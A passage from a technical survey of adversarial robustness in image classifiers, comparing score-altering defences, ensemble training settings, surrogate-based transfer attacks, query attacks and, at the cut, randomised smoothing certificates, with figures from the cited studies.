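An attacker who can choose each query after seeing the last answer does not have that handicap. HopSkipJump's bisection, for example, can find such thresholds directly, and this ensemble always gives the same answer to the same image, as the attack requires. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from the proof on the grounds that direct query attacks need at least 10,000 queries, but HopSkipJump has since needed far fewer on undefended networks. It is unknown whether HopSkipJump would succeed here, because the region where the ensemble declines to answer may keep the attacker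 far from the original image. Shi and colleagues instead trained a surrogate on the ensemble's answers over ten rounds of queries. FGSM perturbations from the surrogate did little damage at low values of $r$, if a refusal to answer is counted as a success for the defence.

### Noise and altered scores against queries

Companies that return scores with their predictions can hinder query attacks by adding noise to the scores, without retraining their models. Suppose the defence adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every logit, and the attacker wants to know whether a change lowered the margin by 0.5. The difference between two noisy margins has a standard deviation of 2, so a single comparison is right only 60% of the time. Averaging 10 queries on each side raises that to 79%, and averaging 100 raises it to 99%. Noise therefore increases the number of queries an attacker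 needs but does not remove the adversarial examples.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, compared several defences that randomise a classifier's answers. They ran Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries. The attack succeeded on 99.4% of images without a defence, 80.5% with noise on the input, 64.1% with noise on the logits and 47.3% with all logits multiplied by a random factor.

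Because averaging weakens random defences, recent work distorts the scores by a fixed rule. An earlier defence of this type, AAA, divides the range of margins into intervals and reverses the order within each. With intervals of length 6, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2, so the displayed margin rises when an attack lowers the true one. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, February 2026) broke AAA with a simple adaptive attack that switches between lowering and raising the displayed margin whenever it stops making progress.

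Their own defence, DLD, cuts each interval into thin bands that alternate between two rules. In one set of bands, a lower true margin gives a lower displayed margin, and in the other it gives a higher one. With their settings, a true margin of 4.0 appears as 0.6, while 3.9 appears as 4.5. Every further improvement within the interval then looks worse to an attacker who has reached 4.0.

The table gives the accuracy of a WideResNet-50 under Square Attack, with a budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries, on 1,000 ImageNet images that the model originally classified correctly. It includes both the original AAA and a later, smoother version. "Annealing" means that the attack sometimes accepts a worse result, but less often as it proceeds.

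| Tactic | No defence | Input noise, 0.01 | AAA, original | AAA, smooth | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 46.4% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Switching direction | 5.9% | 55.5% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Annealing | 58.1% | 56.7% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

DLD's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks was 60.9%, the highest minimum in the comparison. But that minimum came from annealing, a weak attack that left even the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy. The table also includes no attack that averages repeated queries, so it does not show how much of the input noise an attacker could remove.

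Fu and colleagues prove that the standard attack has at most a $0.5^{11}$ (about 0.05%) chance of succeeding against a randomised version of DLD, even with unlimited queries. The proof applies only to this attack and assumes that the starting margin is at least 6 and that each step changes it by at most 0.5. In the experiment, the standard attack still fooled the fixed version on 27.7% of the images.

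Javeri and colleagues' defence, GCD, uses the network's gradients to choose altered scores whose apparent gradient points as far as possible from the true one, while keeping the predicted label and limiting the total change. Each prediction takes about 15% longer. In the CIFAR-10 comparison above, GCD cut Square Attack's success rate to 30.7%, compared with 43.4% for the smooth AAA.

The mean angle between the displayed and true gradients during attacks on CIFAR-10 was only about 25 to 28 degrees. For small steps, Javeri and colleagues' theorem guarantees a wrong comparison only about one time in six at 28 degrees, so the misdirected gradient may not fully explain the drop.

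Their adaptive tests used Square Attack on an ImageNet vision transformer. One attack averages ten answers per query, and the other, called Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls. Against random logit scaling, averaging had a success rate of 36.2% and Pendulum 23.6%. Pendulum raised the success rate against the smooth AAA from 26.7% to 40.5%, consistent with Fu and colleagues' findings.

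Against GCD, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images, more than Pendulum (30.1%) or averaging (24.0%). Averaging identical answers only wastes queries, so the Pendulum and averaging tests don't show how well an attack designed for GCD could do.

An attacker can also ignore the scores and use only the predicted labels. DLD and GCD both preserve the predicted label for every input, so HopSkipJump works as well as it would without them, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge for DLD. For the same reason, a perturbation from a surrogate fools the defended model exactly when it fools the undefended one.

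## One set of ensembles tested against both transfer and query attacks

DLD and GCD alter scores, which hinders query attacks but does nothing against transfer attacks. DVERGE and TRS were tested against transfer attacks but not query attacks. Zimmer and Karame ran both kinds of black-box attack on the same ensembles. They varied ordinary training settings rather than adding a special defence, and in some ensembles they gave each member its own share of the training data.

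### The ensembles and the attacks

Most of the experiments use ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Stochastic gradient descent trains each network by computing the gradient $g_t$ of the loss on a small batch of images and updating the weights θ:

$$v_t = \mu v_{t-1} + g_t + \lambda\theta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta v_t.$$

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. The weight decay λ pulls the weights towards zero, and the momentum μ carries over part of the previous step. By default, η is 0.1, λ is 0.0005, μ is 0.9 and each batch holds 128 images. Zimmer and Karame changed one of these four settings at a time.

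Each ensemble has three, five or seven members and averages their logits. In some ensembles, every member trains on the full data and the members differ only in their random starting weights. In others, each member trains on a separate, non-overlapping share of the training images. With seven members and a fifth of the images held back for validation, each share contains about 5,700 images.

Both attacks used 1,000 test images and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The transfer attack was the Common Weakness attack, computed jointly on ten surrogates with various architectures, all trained with the default settings. The query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries per image. On ImageNet, Zimmer and Karame used a single network and varied only the learning rate.

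### How the learning rate changes the loss surface

A high learning rate $\eta$ keeps training away from sharply curved minima. For a single weight $w$ with loss $sw^2/2$, where $s$ is the curvature, the gradient is $sw$. A plain gradient step turns $w$ into $(1-\eta s)w$, which is closer to the minimum only if $\eta s < 2$. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 20 if $\eta = 0.1$, or below 20,000 if $\eta = 0.0001$. The relationship holds approximately for training in small batches. Larger batches and weaker weight decay also tend to lead to sharper minima.

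This is curvature with respect to the weights, whereas an attacker changes the pixels. The two are related because the first layer multiplies pixels by weights, so a small change to the pixels has the same effect on that layer's output as some small change to its weights. Zimmer and Karame measured the curvature with respect to the pixels on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that it rose as the learning rate fell.

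Curvature can bring errors closer. Suppose that the loss has to rise by 1 before the network misclassifies an image, and that it has a slope of 4 in some direction. Without curvature, the nearest error in that direction is at a distance of 0.25. With a curvature of 40, the loss rises by $4\delta + 20\delta^2$, which reaches 1 at about 0.145. Zimmer and Karame cite a general lower bound on the size of a successful perturbation,

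$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma\frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3},$$

where $c$ is the necessary rise in loss, $g$ the gradient at the image and σ the largest curvature there. The bound falls as σ rises. They use it to explain why query attacks succeed more often on curved models, but it applies to any attack, including PGD.

Transfer is less straightforward, because the rise in the target's loss is roughly proportional to the cosine between the two models' gradients and to the length of the target's gradient. A less smooth target tends to have a longer gradient, which helps the attacker, but its gradient may also point in a different direction from a smooth surrogate's, which hinders the attacker. The outcome depends on which effect is larger.

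Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, emphasise the length of the gradient. In their white-box tests on handwritten eights and nines, strongly regularised models had shorter gradients and were harder to fool than weakly regularised models of the same type. They advise defenders to choose simpler models, and according to *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023), smoother models are also less complex. Zimmer and Karame in effect recommend the opposite against transfer attacks, because the gradient's direction changed a great deal in their measurements. As the target's learning rate decreased, the median cosine between its gradient and that of a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 fell from about 0.25 to nearly 0. If the cosine fell to 0.02, the target's gradient would have to become more than twelve times as long to compensate.

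Their formal argument is less convincing than this measurement, so the case for curvature as a defence against transfer rests on the experiments. They start from the upper bound on transfer in *TRS* and give the surrogate and the target separate constants. Their proposition is that the bound falls when the target's curvature rises. But more curvature on its own raises the bound, as it did in *TRS*. The proposition can hold only if the cosine falls enough to compensate, and a fall from 0.25 to 0 lowers the term that contains the cosine by only about 5%.

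### What the two attacks left

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the default learning rate and at the lowest one tested. "Shares" means that the members trained on separate images with the same mix of classes.

| Target | Learning rate | Unaltered | Transfer | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| One network | 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| Seven members, full data | 0.1 | 96% | 0% | 40% |
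| Seven members, full data | 0.0001 | 87% | 52% | 28% |
| Seven members, shares | 0.1 | 86% | 63% | 41% |
| Seven members, shares | 0.0001 | 65% | 61% | 20% |

At the default learning rate, averaging seven networks trained on the full data gave no protection against transfer attacks but raised accuracy under Square Attack from 26% to 40%. Training the seven networks on separate shares of the data raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 0% to 63% but hardly changed accuracy under query attacks. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 percentage points.

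Lowering the learning rate of the full-data ensemble raised its accuracy under transfer attacks from 0% to 52% but lowered its accuracy under query attacks from 40% to 28%. Lower accuracy on unaltered images explains only part of that drop. Of the images the ensemble classified correctly before the query attacks, the share it still classified correctly afterward also fell, from about 42% to 32%.

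Combining separate shares with a very low learning rate gained nothing. The resulting ensemble misclassified a third of the unaltered images. The transfer attack fooled it on few of the rest, which left it with 61% accuracy under transfer.

Small differences in the query results mean little. The full-data ensemble of seven with default settings appears in four of Zimmer and Karame's experiments, and its accuracy under Square Attack was 38%, 40%, 40% and 48%, even though each figure is an average over three training runs. The drop at the low learning rate is more credible because it also occurred for the single network and for the ensemble trained on shares of the data.

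The lower accuracy of networks trained at a very low learning rate probably does not explain why perturbations fail to transfer to them. A single network with a weight decay of 0.01 had only 79% accuracy on unaltered images, and the transfer attack reduced it to 11%. The network trained at a learning rate of 0.0001 was about as inaccurate on unaltered images but kept 48% accuracy under the attack. Strong weight decay should make the loss surface smoother, while a low learning rate should make it more curved, so the difference supports the explanation based on curvature.

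The opposite effects on the two attacks are clearest for the learning rate. Other settings sometimes improved resistance to transfer at little or no cost under queries:

- For one network, lowering the weight decay to 0.00001 or less raised accuracy under transfer from 0% to between 16% and 41%. Accuracy under queries was between 23% and 28%, compared with 28% at the default.
- For seven members trained on the full data, increasing the batch size from 128 to 2,048 raised accuracy under transfer from 0% to 27%. Accuracy under queries was 47% instead of 48%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 3 points.
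- For five members with another architecture, MobileNetV2, and uneven shares of the classes, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.004 raised accuracy under transfer from 12% to 64%. Accuracy under queries was 34% at both rates, though it fell at much lower rates.

On ImageNet, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but reduced it from 34% to 12% under query attacks and from 69% to 47% on unaltered images.

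### Separate data or less data

Zimmer and Karame attribute the resistance of ensembles trained on separate shares of the data partly to the differences this creates between members. But at the default learning rate, accuracy under transfer attacks was 7% with three members, 45% with five and 63% with seven. The three members had no training images in common either, so separate data cannot be enough on its own.

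Adding members also reduces the training data for each, from about 13,300 images with three members to 5,700 with seven. With less data, each member gets fewer weight updates per pass. Training all seven members on the same seventh of the data would help to separate these explanations, but the experiments do not include this test.

Demontis and colleagues provide some evidence that training on separate data does not prevent transfer. They trained targets and surrogates on different sets of 5,900 digits, and many of the perturbations still transferred. Training the surrogates on only a fifth of their set made little difference. But their task had just two classes, and their models were much simpler than a ResNet.

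*On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks* (Andreina, Zimmer and Karame, 2024) had already compared the two ways of training. Under the Common Weakness attack on CIFAR-10, at the same 8/255 budget, full-data ensembles of three, five and seven members scored 31%, 37% and 39%. Ensembles trained on separate shares, with each member's settings tuned on its own share, scored 59%, 69% and 73%. In a regression, the separate tuning accounted for 34.5 points of robust accuracy, while varying the architecture, the optimiser or the learning-rate schedule showed no significant effect.

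The 34.5-point gain combines the effects of separate tuning and separate data, because all the separately tuned ensembles also used separate data and the ordinary ones used neither. The later study used the same settings for all members. With three members and default settings, ensembles trained on separate data had an accuracy of 7%, which suggests that much of the earlier gain came from the tuning. On Fashion-MNIST, where ordinary ensembles already scored about 95%, the estimated improvement was 0.3 points and was not statistically significant.

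The earlier study by Andreina and colleagues also measures robust accuracy somewhat generously. It counts an attack as successful only if the prediction changes, so an image that the ensemble already misclassified can count as robust. One seven-member ensemble scored higher under attack (80%) than on unaltered images (79%). Zimmer and Karame give a similar formula, but their figures suggest that they counted only correct answers as robust. A MobileNetV2 ensemble with 46% accuracy on unaltered images scored 43% under transfer attack, and would probably have scored much higher if unchanged errors had counted.

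### Tuning for both attacks

Zimmer and Karame used a genetic algorithm to find settings that work against both attacks. The algorithm tries combinations of settings and builds new ones from the best. It tested 100 combinations, selecting for high accuracy on unaltered images and a high value for the lower of the two robust accuracies. The table compares the chosen models with adversarial training. Zimmer and Karame report the results for adversarial training as differences from each tuned model, and all four sets of differences give the same figures for adversarial training.

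| Model | Unaltered | Transfer | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven members, full data, tuned | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five members, shares, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Three members, uneven shares, tuned | 90% | 51% | 47% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Tuning raised the full-data ensemble's accuracy under transfer attacks from 0% with default settings to 47%, while its accuracy under query attacks stayed within the range of the repeated default runs. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 96% to 90%. Picking the best of 100 noisy results tends to overstate how well the chosen settings would do in a new test.

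For the single network and the full-data ensemble, the search selected learning rates of 0.13 and 0.14, slightly above the default, with batches of 1,024 images and weaker weight decay. These settings still fit the curvature explanation, because curvature depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, and that ratio was about a sixth of the default.

Adversarial training did better than every tuned model, by 7 to 22 points under transfer attacks and 21 to 38 points under query attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only 1 to 4 points lower. Zimmer and Karame defend tuning on the grounds that it takes less computation. Adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model, while the tuned models needed an average of 41 passes through the data, compared with 186 at the default settings. However, those 41 passes do not include the search, which involved training models with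 all 100 combinations.

Compressing each image as a JPEG before classifying it was another alternative that took little compute. For the five members trained on shares, it worked about as well as tuning, with 85% accuracy on unaltered images, 63% under transfer attacks and 42% under query attacks. For a single network, it was clearly worse under transfer attacks, at 35%.

Taking the lower of the two robust accuracies may also overstate the tuned models' robustness, since an attacker can try both attacks on every image. The tuned full-data ensemble classified 90% of unaltered images correctly, 47% under the transfer attack and 46% under the query attack. If both attacks used the same images, it classified between 3% and 46% correctly under both, depending on how much the two correctly classified sets overlap. The same calculation gives between 51% and 68% for the adversarially trained model,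 so even its lowest possible accuracy is higher than the tuned ensemble's highest.

### Robustness or a poor match with the attack

The results for the full-data ensemble with default settings show that surviving 500 queries is weak evidence of robustness. The transfer attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 0%, so nearly every image had an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. Square Attack still left 40% of the images correctly classified. That 40% reflects how slow the search is, and a longer search would probably find adversarial examples for many of those images. AutoAttack gives Square Attack 5,000 queries, ten times as many. Zimmer and Karame did not test a larger query budget or a decision-based attack such as HopSkipJump.

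The same ensemble trained at 0.0001 showed the reverse, keeping 52% accuracy under transfer but only 28% under Square Attack. So for about a quarter of the images, a short search could find an error that the transferred perturbation did not cause. The same gap was 22 points for the seven members trained on shares at the default rate. High accuracy under transfer was therefore partly due to a mismatch between these targets and the ten surrogates.

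All ten surrogates were trained with the default settings, none at a low learning rate or on a small share of the data, so they resembled a target less as its training became more unusual. With DVERGE, surrogates trained by the target's own method cut accuracy under transfer by more than half. An attacker who suspects unusual settings could likewise train surrogates with a range of learning rates.

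It is uncertain how much surrogates trained at the target's low learning rate would help. Their training would match the target's more closely, but their loss surfaces would also be more irregular. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks generally transferred better from smoother surrogates, because an irregular loss surface leads the attack to errors that other models do not share. The choice of surrogates and targets clearly matters, since full-data ensembles of seven kept 39% accuracy in the 2024 study and 0% in the later one under the same type of attack and budget.

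Zimmer and Karame also did not run a white-box attack on their ensembles. If a low learning rate does bring errors closer to the inputs, PGD should find many of the errors that the transferred perturbations missed, unless the irregular surface also makes its gradients unreliable.

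## Whether defences that pass strong white-box tests also resist black-box attacks

A white-box test of Zimmer and Karame's ensembles would also have been informative about black-box attacks. An attacker with full knowledge can use any perturbation that a black-box attacker can find, so a strong enough white-box attack shows roughly the most damage a black-box attack could do.

### What a white-box result implies

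Let $R^*$ be a classifier's true robust accuracy, $R_A$ its accuracy after a white-box attack $A$ and $R_B$ its accuracy after a black-box attack $B$ with the same budget. Neither attack can push accuracy below $R^*$, and therefore

$$R_A - R_B \;\le\; R_A - R^*.$$

The right-hand side is the amount by which the white-box attack fell short of the worst case. If that attack leaves 60% accuracy and the worst case is 58%, no black-box attack can reduce accuracy below 58%, whether it uses a surrogate, queries or any other method.

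The inequality always holds, but it is useful only when the gap between its two sides is small. The gap often seems small for adversarially trained networks. On one leading CIFAR-10 model, a further attack lowered accuracy only about 2 points below what AutoAttack had measured. Gradient masking can make the gap very large, as it did for the Bayesian ensembles that resisted PGD but not a genetic search.

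Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high AutoAttack score may come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that AutoAttack offers no way to tell which. They instead run a large pool of attacks and keep, for each image, the smallest perturbation any attack finds. They then choose combinations of attacks that need less computation but come close to the result of the whole pool. With an $L_\infty$ budget, these combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of 13 defences.

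This measures the distance to the best known attack, which may be weaker than the worst case. These attacks typically follow gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could mislead most of them at once.

The white-box test and the black-box attack also have to use the same norm and budget. A model that resists small changes to every pixel may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels, and a test in $L_\infty$ does not limit the damage those larger changes can do. Model rankings change with the size of the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε in $L_\infty$ on ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places in the ranking.

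### Black-box attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tests whether white-box robustness carries over to black-box attacks on ImageNet. The February 2026 revision covers 13 black-box attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. Nine are transfer attacks. Square Attack and SignFlip query the target without a surrogate, and SignFlip needs only labels. The other two, BASES and TREMBA, combine surrogates with queries. The success rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes.

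The opening experiment compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, using 5,000 images and surrogates with ordinary training. BASES fooled the ordinary network 81.08% of the time and the adversarially trained one 2.83%. For TREMBA, the rates were 89.56% and 3.56%. LGV is a transfer attack that trains one surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects copies along the way. Its success rate was 90.11% on the ordinary network and under 3% on the adversarially trained one. With four times as much computation, BASES and TREMBA fooled the adversarially trained network 2.56% and 5.24% of the time.

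Square Attack was the most successful black-box attack on that network, with a success rate of 16.05% after up to 1,000 queries per image. AutoAttack, which uses the network's weights, had a success rate of 43.84%.

Djilani and colleagues attacked nine models from RobustBench, although their abstract counts eight defences. The table gives success rates for six of the nine. The three ResNets had standard adversarial training. The ConvNeXt networks (convolutional) and Swin-L (a transformer) also had adversarial training, but with far more pretraining and data augmentation.

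| Defended model | AutoAttack | LGV | TREMBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 2.27% | 4.06% | 20.58% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.84% | 2.92% | 3.56% | 16.05% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.87% | 2.58% | 3.22% | 15.09% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.01% | 0.92% | 1.34% | 8.90% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 1.07% | 1.47% | 8.56% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 1.03% | 1.25% | 8.65% |

Models that resisted AutoAttack better also resisted Square Attack better. In every row, Square Attack's success rate is between 32% and 41% of AutoAttack's. Some of this agreement is automatic, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack with five times as many queries. Transfer attacks also succeed less often on the models that resist AutoAttack better, but many of the differences are tiny, and half a percentage point is only 25 of the 5,000 images.

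The choice of models also favours the argument. RobustBench's standard test excludes classifiers with zero gradients or random outputs, so the defences most likely to mask their gradients were not in the comparison. Djilani and colleagues leave randomised and obfuscated defences to future work. Their results support using AutoAttack as a guide to black-box robustness for adversarially trained networks, but provide little evidence about forests, hard-voting ensembles or ensembles that pick a member at random.

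### An ensemble that changes rank with the surrogate

One of the nine models is an ensemble of an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one. AutoAttack had its lowest success rate on this ensemble (25.48%), but BASES had its highest (4.77%). Seven of the attacks, including BASES, worked better on this ensemble than on the plain adversarially trained ResNet-50.

This doesn't contradict the inequality, since 4.77% is still far below 25.48%. The white-box success rate is an upper bound on the black-box success rate, but two models with the same bound can have different black-box rates. Models can therefore rank differently under AutoAttack than under a particular transfer attack.

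Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ensemble's ordinary member shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogates. Their next experiment supports this: they repeated the attacks with adversarially trained surrogates, mainly a WideResNet-101-2. For BASES they added Swin-B, a smaller version of Swin-L with the same kind of training. "Momentum" in the table is iterated FGSM with momentum.

| Target | Momentum, ordinary surrogate | Momentum, robust surrogate | BASES, ordinary surrogates | BASES, robust surrogates |
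|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 51.62% | 15.96% | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.98% | 12.44% | 2.36% | 11.95% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.60% | 9.67% | 1.16% | 12.02% |
| Swin-L | 0.51% | 8.94% | 1.26% | 12.55% |
| Ensemble | 2.00% | 7.59% | 4.77% | 11.77% |

Robust surrogates raised attack success against the defended targets by an average of 6.42 percentage points (6.49 in the paper's introduction) but lowered it by 35.19 points against the undefended one. The gradients of robust targets were also more closely aligned with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, which fits this pattern.

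With ordinary surrogates, all eleven attacks in this experiment fooled the ensemble more often than they fooled Swin-L, but with robust surrogates, eight of the eleven fooled the ensemble less often. A transfer test that uses only one kind of surrogate can therefore rank an ensemble incorrectly against another model, especially if the ensemble's members were trained differently.

Using a robust surrogate raised LGV's success rate on Swin-L only from 1.10% to 1.57%. LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, and this destroyed the surrogate's robustness. All ten LGV copies that Djilani and colleagues checked had 0% robust accuracy. Ten copies made by GHOST, which only perturbs the network's skip connections, averaged 51.54%, and GHOST's success rate on Swin-L rose from 0.53% to 8.16%.

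BASES with robust surrogates, the best of these attacks on Swin-L, succeeded less than half as often as AutoAttack. Better transfer attacks may close some of that gap, but they cannot exceed AutoAttack's 25.98% success rate unless AutoAttack missed some of the model's errors.

### Whether queries improve a transfer attack

BASES, which Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, gives each surrogate $f_i$ a weight $w_i$ and computes

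$$\delta(w) = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \sum_i w_i\, L(f_i(x+\delta), y).$$

It submits $x + \delta(w)$ to the target, adjusts the weights $w$ according to the output and repeats. Several other attacks similarly use queries to refine a transferred perturbation, and their designers report high success after only a few queries.

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) tested how much the refinement contributes. The benchmark covers 15 attacks and 11 target models in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some settings use surrogates from the target's own architecture family, some use surrogates from other families, and some use robust targets.

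The choice of surrogates mattered most. Attacks succeeded often when the surrogates came from the target's family and far less often when the families differed. Refinement added little or nothing. Attacks that weighted the surrogates equally and used queries only to check whether the current perturbation worked did better than those that kept adjusting the weights.

An attacker can use queries to find the best perturbation that a pool of surrogates offers, but a simple calculation suggests that queries cannot make up for a poor pool. For a small step, the attack moves along a weighted sum of the surrogates' gradients. If each of those gradients is at right angles to the target's gradient, so is every weighted sum of them, and no choice of weights raises the target's loss.

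On ImageNet, BASES used ten surrogates where most of the transfer attacks used one, so its higher success against the undefended ResNet-50 may come more from the larger pool than from its queries. Brau and colleagues list earlier attacks tested with anywhere from 3 to 20 surrogates, which makes the attacks' published success rates hard to compare. Wang and colleagues warn that the lack of a standard way to evaluate transfer attacks may have biased past assessments.

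The finding does not extend to query attacks in general. Square Attack uses the target model's outputs to change the image directly, so it is not limited to what a set of surrogates can produce. It had the highest black-box success rate in every row of the first table above. Brau and colleagues, like Djilani and colleagues, found that robust targets remain an open problem for the attacks they tested.

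### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

An older study reached a much less reassuring conclusion about defences. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested nine defences from 2018 onwards, three of them ensembles. Their strongest attacker has the target's training images and can ask for its label on any image, but sees no scores. The attack, which follows a 2017 method by Papernot and colleagues, works like this on CIFAR-10:

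1. Submit the 50,000 training images to the target and record its labels.
2. Train a small convolutional network on the images with those labels.
3. Add an altered copy of each image, made by a step of 0.1 along the sign of the surrogate's gradient.
4. Label the enlarged set and train again, for four rounds in all.
5. Compute perturbations on the finished surrogate and submit them.

Each round doubles the set, so the last round needs labels for 400,000 images. But the attacker only has to query the target for these labels once, and can then use the surrogate on any number of new images.

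Mahmood and colleagues report each defence's gain, which is its accuracy on the attacked images minus the accuracy of an undefended network under the same attack. Seven of the nine defences gained less than 25 percentage points on each dataset. The table gives the ensembles' gains in percentage points under an untargeted attack with momentum. "Original labels" means that the attacker had the training data but never queried the target.

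| Ensemble | Change on unaltered images, CIFAR-10 | Original labels, CIFAR-10 | Target's labels, CIFAR-10 | Target's labels, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, three members | +1.5 | +0.1 | −11.2 | −0.7 |
| ECOC, four members | −3.7 | −0.3 | −3.0 | +7.4 |
| BUZz, two members | −7.7 | +31.5 | +49.3 | +62.0 |
| BUZz, eight members | −17.1 | +50.8 | +66.7 | +80.9 |

ADP, which trains its members to disagree about the wrong classes, did no better than a single ordinary network when the attacker used the original labels, and clearly worse when the attacker used labels from the ensemble. Mahmood and colleagues had no good explanation for the drop. ECOC, which gives each class a codeword and has its members predict the bits, did slightly worse than no defence on CIFAR-10 and slightly better on Fashion-MNIST. Its members were smaller than the undefended ResNet-56 it was compared with on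 CIFAR-10, so the architecture may account for some of the difference.

### Ensembles that refuse to answer

BUZz, the exception among the ensembles, comes from the same group. In *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*, Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) gave each member its own fixed, secret transformation of the image. The ensemble returns a class only if all the members agree, and otherwise labels the image as adversarial. To succeed, an attacker has to push every member into the same wrong class, whereas with a majority vote among eight members, five would be enough.

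Requiring all members to agree lowers accuracy on ordinary images, because one mistaken member makes the ensemble refuse to classify. If eight members were each right 96% of the time and made their errors independently, all eight would be right only 72% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the eight-member BUZz ensemble had about 76% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 93% for the undefended network.

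The gains in the table leave out this cost, since the attack starts only from images that the model classifies correctly. The 2019 paper gives a formula that includes it. If $p$ is the undefended accuracy, γ the accuracy lost to the defence and α the attack's success rate, the share of images that the ensemble handles properly under attack is

$$(p-\gamma)(1-\alpha).$$

The 2020 figures for CIFAR-10 give 0.757 × 0.926, or about 70%. The undefended network gets about 24%, so the gain is 46 points instead of 66.7. That is still a large improvement, but the calculation counts every refusal on an attacked image as a success. An attacker who only wants the system to stop recognising an image needs to make only one member misclassify it.

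The refusals also weakened the attack, because the attackers discarded every image that BUZz declined to label and so trained their surrogates on less data. When the attacker switched from the original labels to the target's, the undefended network's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 38.4% to 25.9%, while the figure for eight-member BUZz rose from 89.2% to 92.6%. BUZz's gain over the undefended network therefore grew from 50.8 to 66.7 points, mostly because the undefended network did worse. Mahmood and colleagues leave open whether a surrogate that also learned from the refusals would transfer better.

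No white-box result supports these numbers, because the 2019 paper assumes the attacker never sees the weights. Both papers also leave out attacks that only query the target. The 2020 paper excludes them on the grounds that a little randomness defeats them, but that reason does not apply to BUZz, whose transformations are fixed. An attacker could run HopSkipJump directly on BUZz, although its refusals might interfere, as with Shi and colleagues' ensemble.

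### Why the studies disagree

The two studies differ mainly in the defences they tested. Mahmood and colleagues left out adversarial training because it can be combined with almost any other defence and would have obscured how much each defence contributes. Eight of the nine models in *RobustBlack* use adversarial training throughout, and the ensemble has an adversarially trained member.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had already broken ADP and ECOC with better white-box attacks in 2020, so the poor results for both do not contradict the argument that defences with strong white-box results also resist black-box attacks. The same is true of k-winners-take-all, a single-network defence in the study that masks gradients by design. It did 12.4 points worse than no defence on CIFAR-10 under the attack with the target's labels. BUZz also falls outside the argument, because resistance to black-box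 attacks does not imply resistance to white-box ones.

In the 2020 study, training a surrogate on the target's labels made it more effective, but access to the training images mattered at least as much. Attackers who had the target's labels but only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 79.3%. With 75% of the images they reduced it to 39.2%, about as low as attackers did with all the images and no queries.

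None of the surrogates in *RobustBlack* were trained on the target's outputs. The gains from robust surrogates suggest that attacks would transfer even better from a surrogate that imitated a robust target more closely, but ordinary training on the target's labels might not reproduce its robustness. An attacker could instead train the surrogate adversarially on the target's outputs. On Swin-L, this could raise the success rate well above 12.55%, but not much above AutoAttack's 25.98% unless AutoAttack missed many vulnerable inputs.

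## Certificates that hold against every attack within a radius

AutoAttack's success rate on Swin-L is a lower bound on the damage that an attacker can do, while a certificate gives an upper bound. For a classifier $g$ and an input $x$, a certificate has the form

$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) \quad\text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2 < R.$$

A certificate is hard to prove, but unlike a guarantee against a specific attack, it covers every perturbation δ within the radius, whether the attacker found it using the target's gradient, a surrogate or queries.

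### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network at all. They take any classifier $f$, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and build a new classifier that returns whichever class $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

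Suppose $f$ returns the most common class with a probability of at least $p > 1/2$. The prediction of $g$ then stays the same within the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

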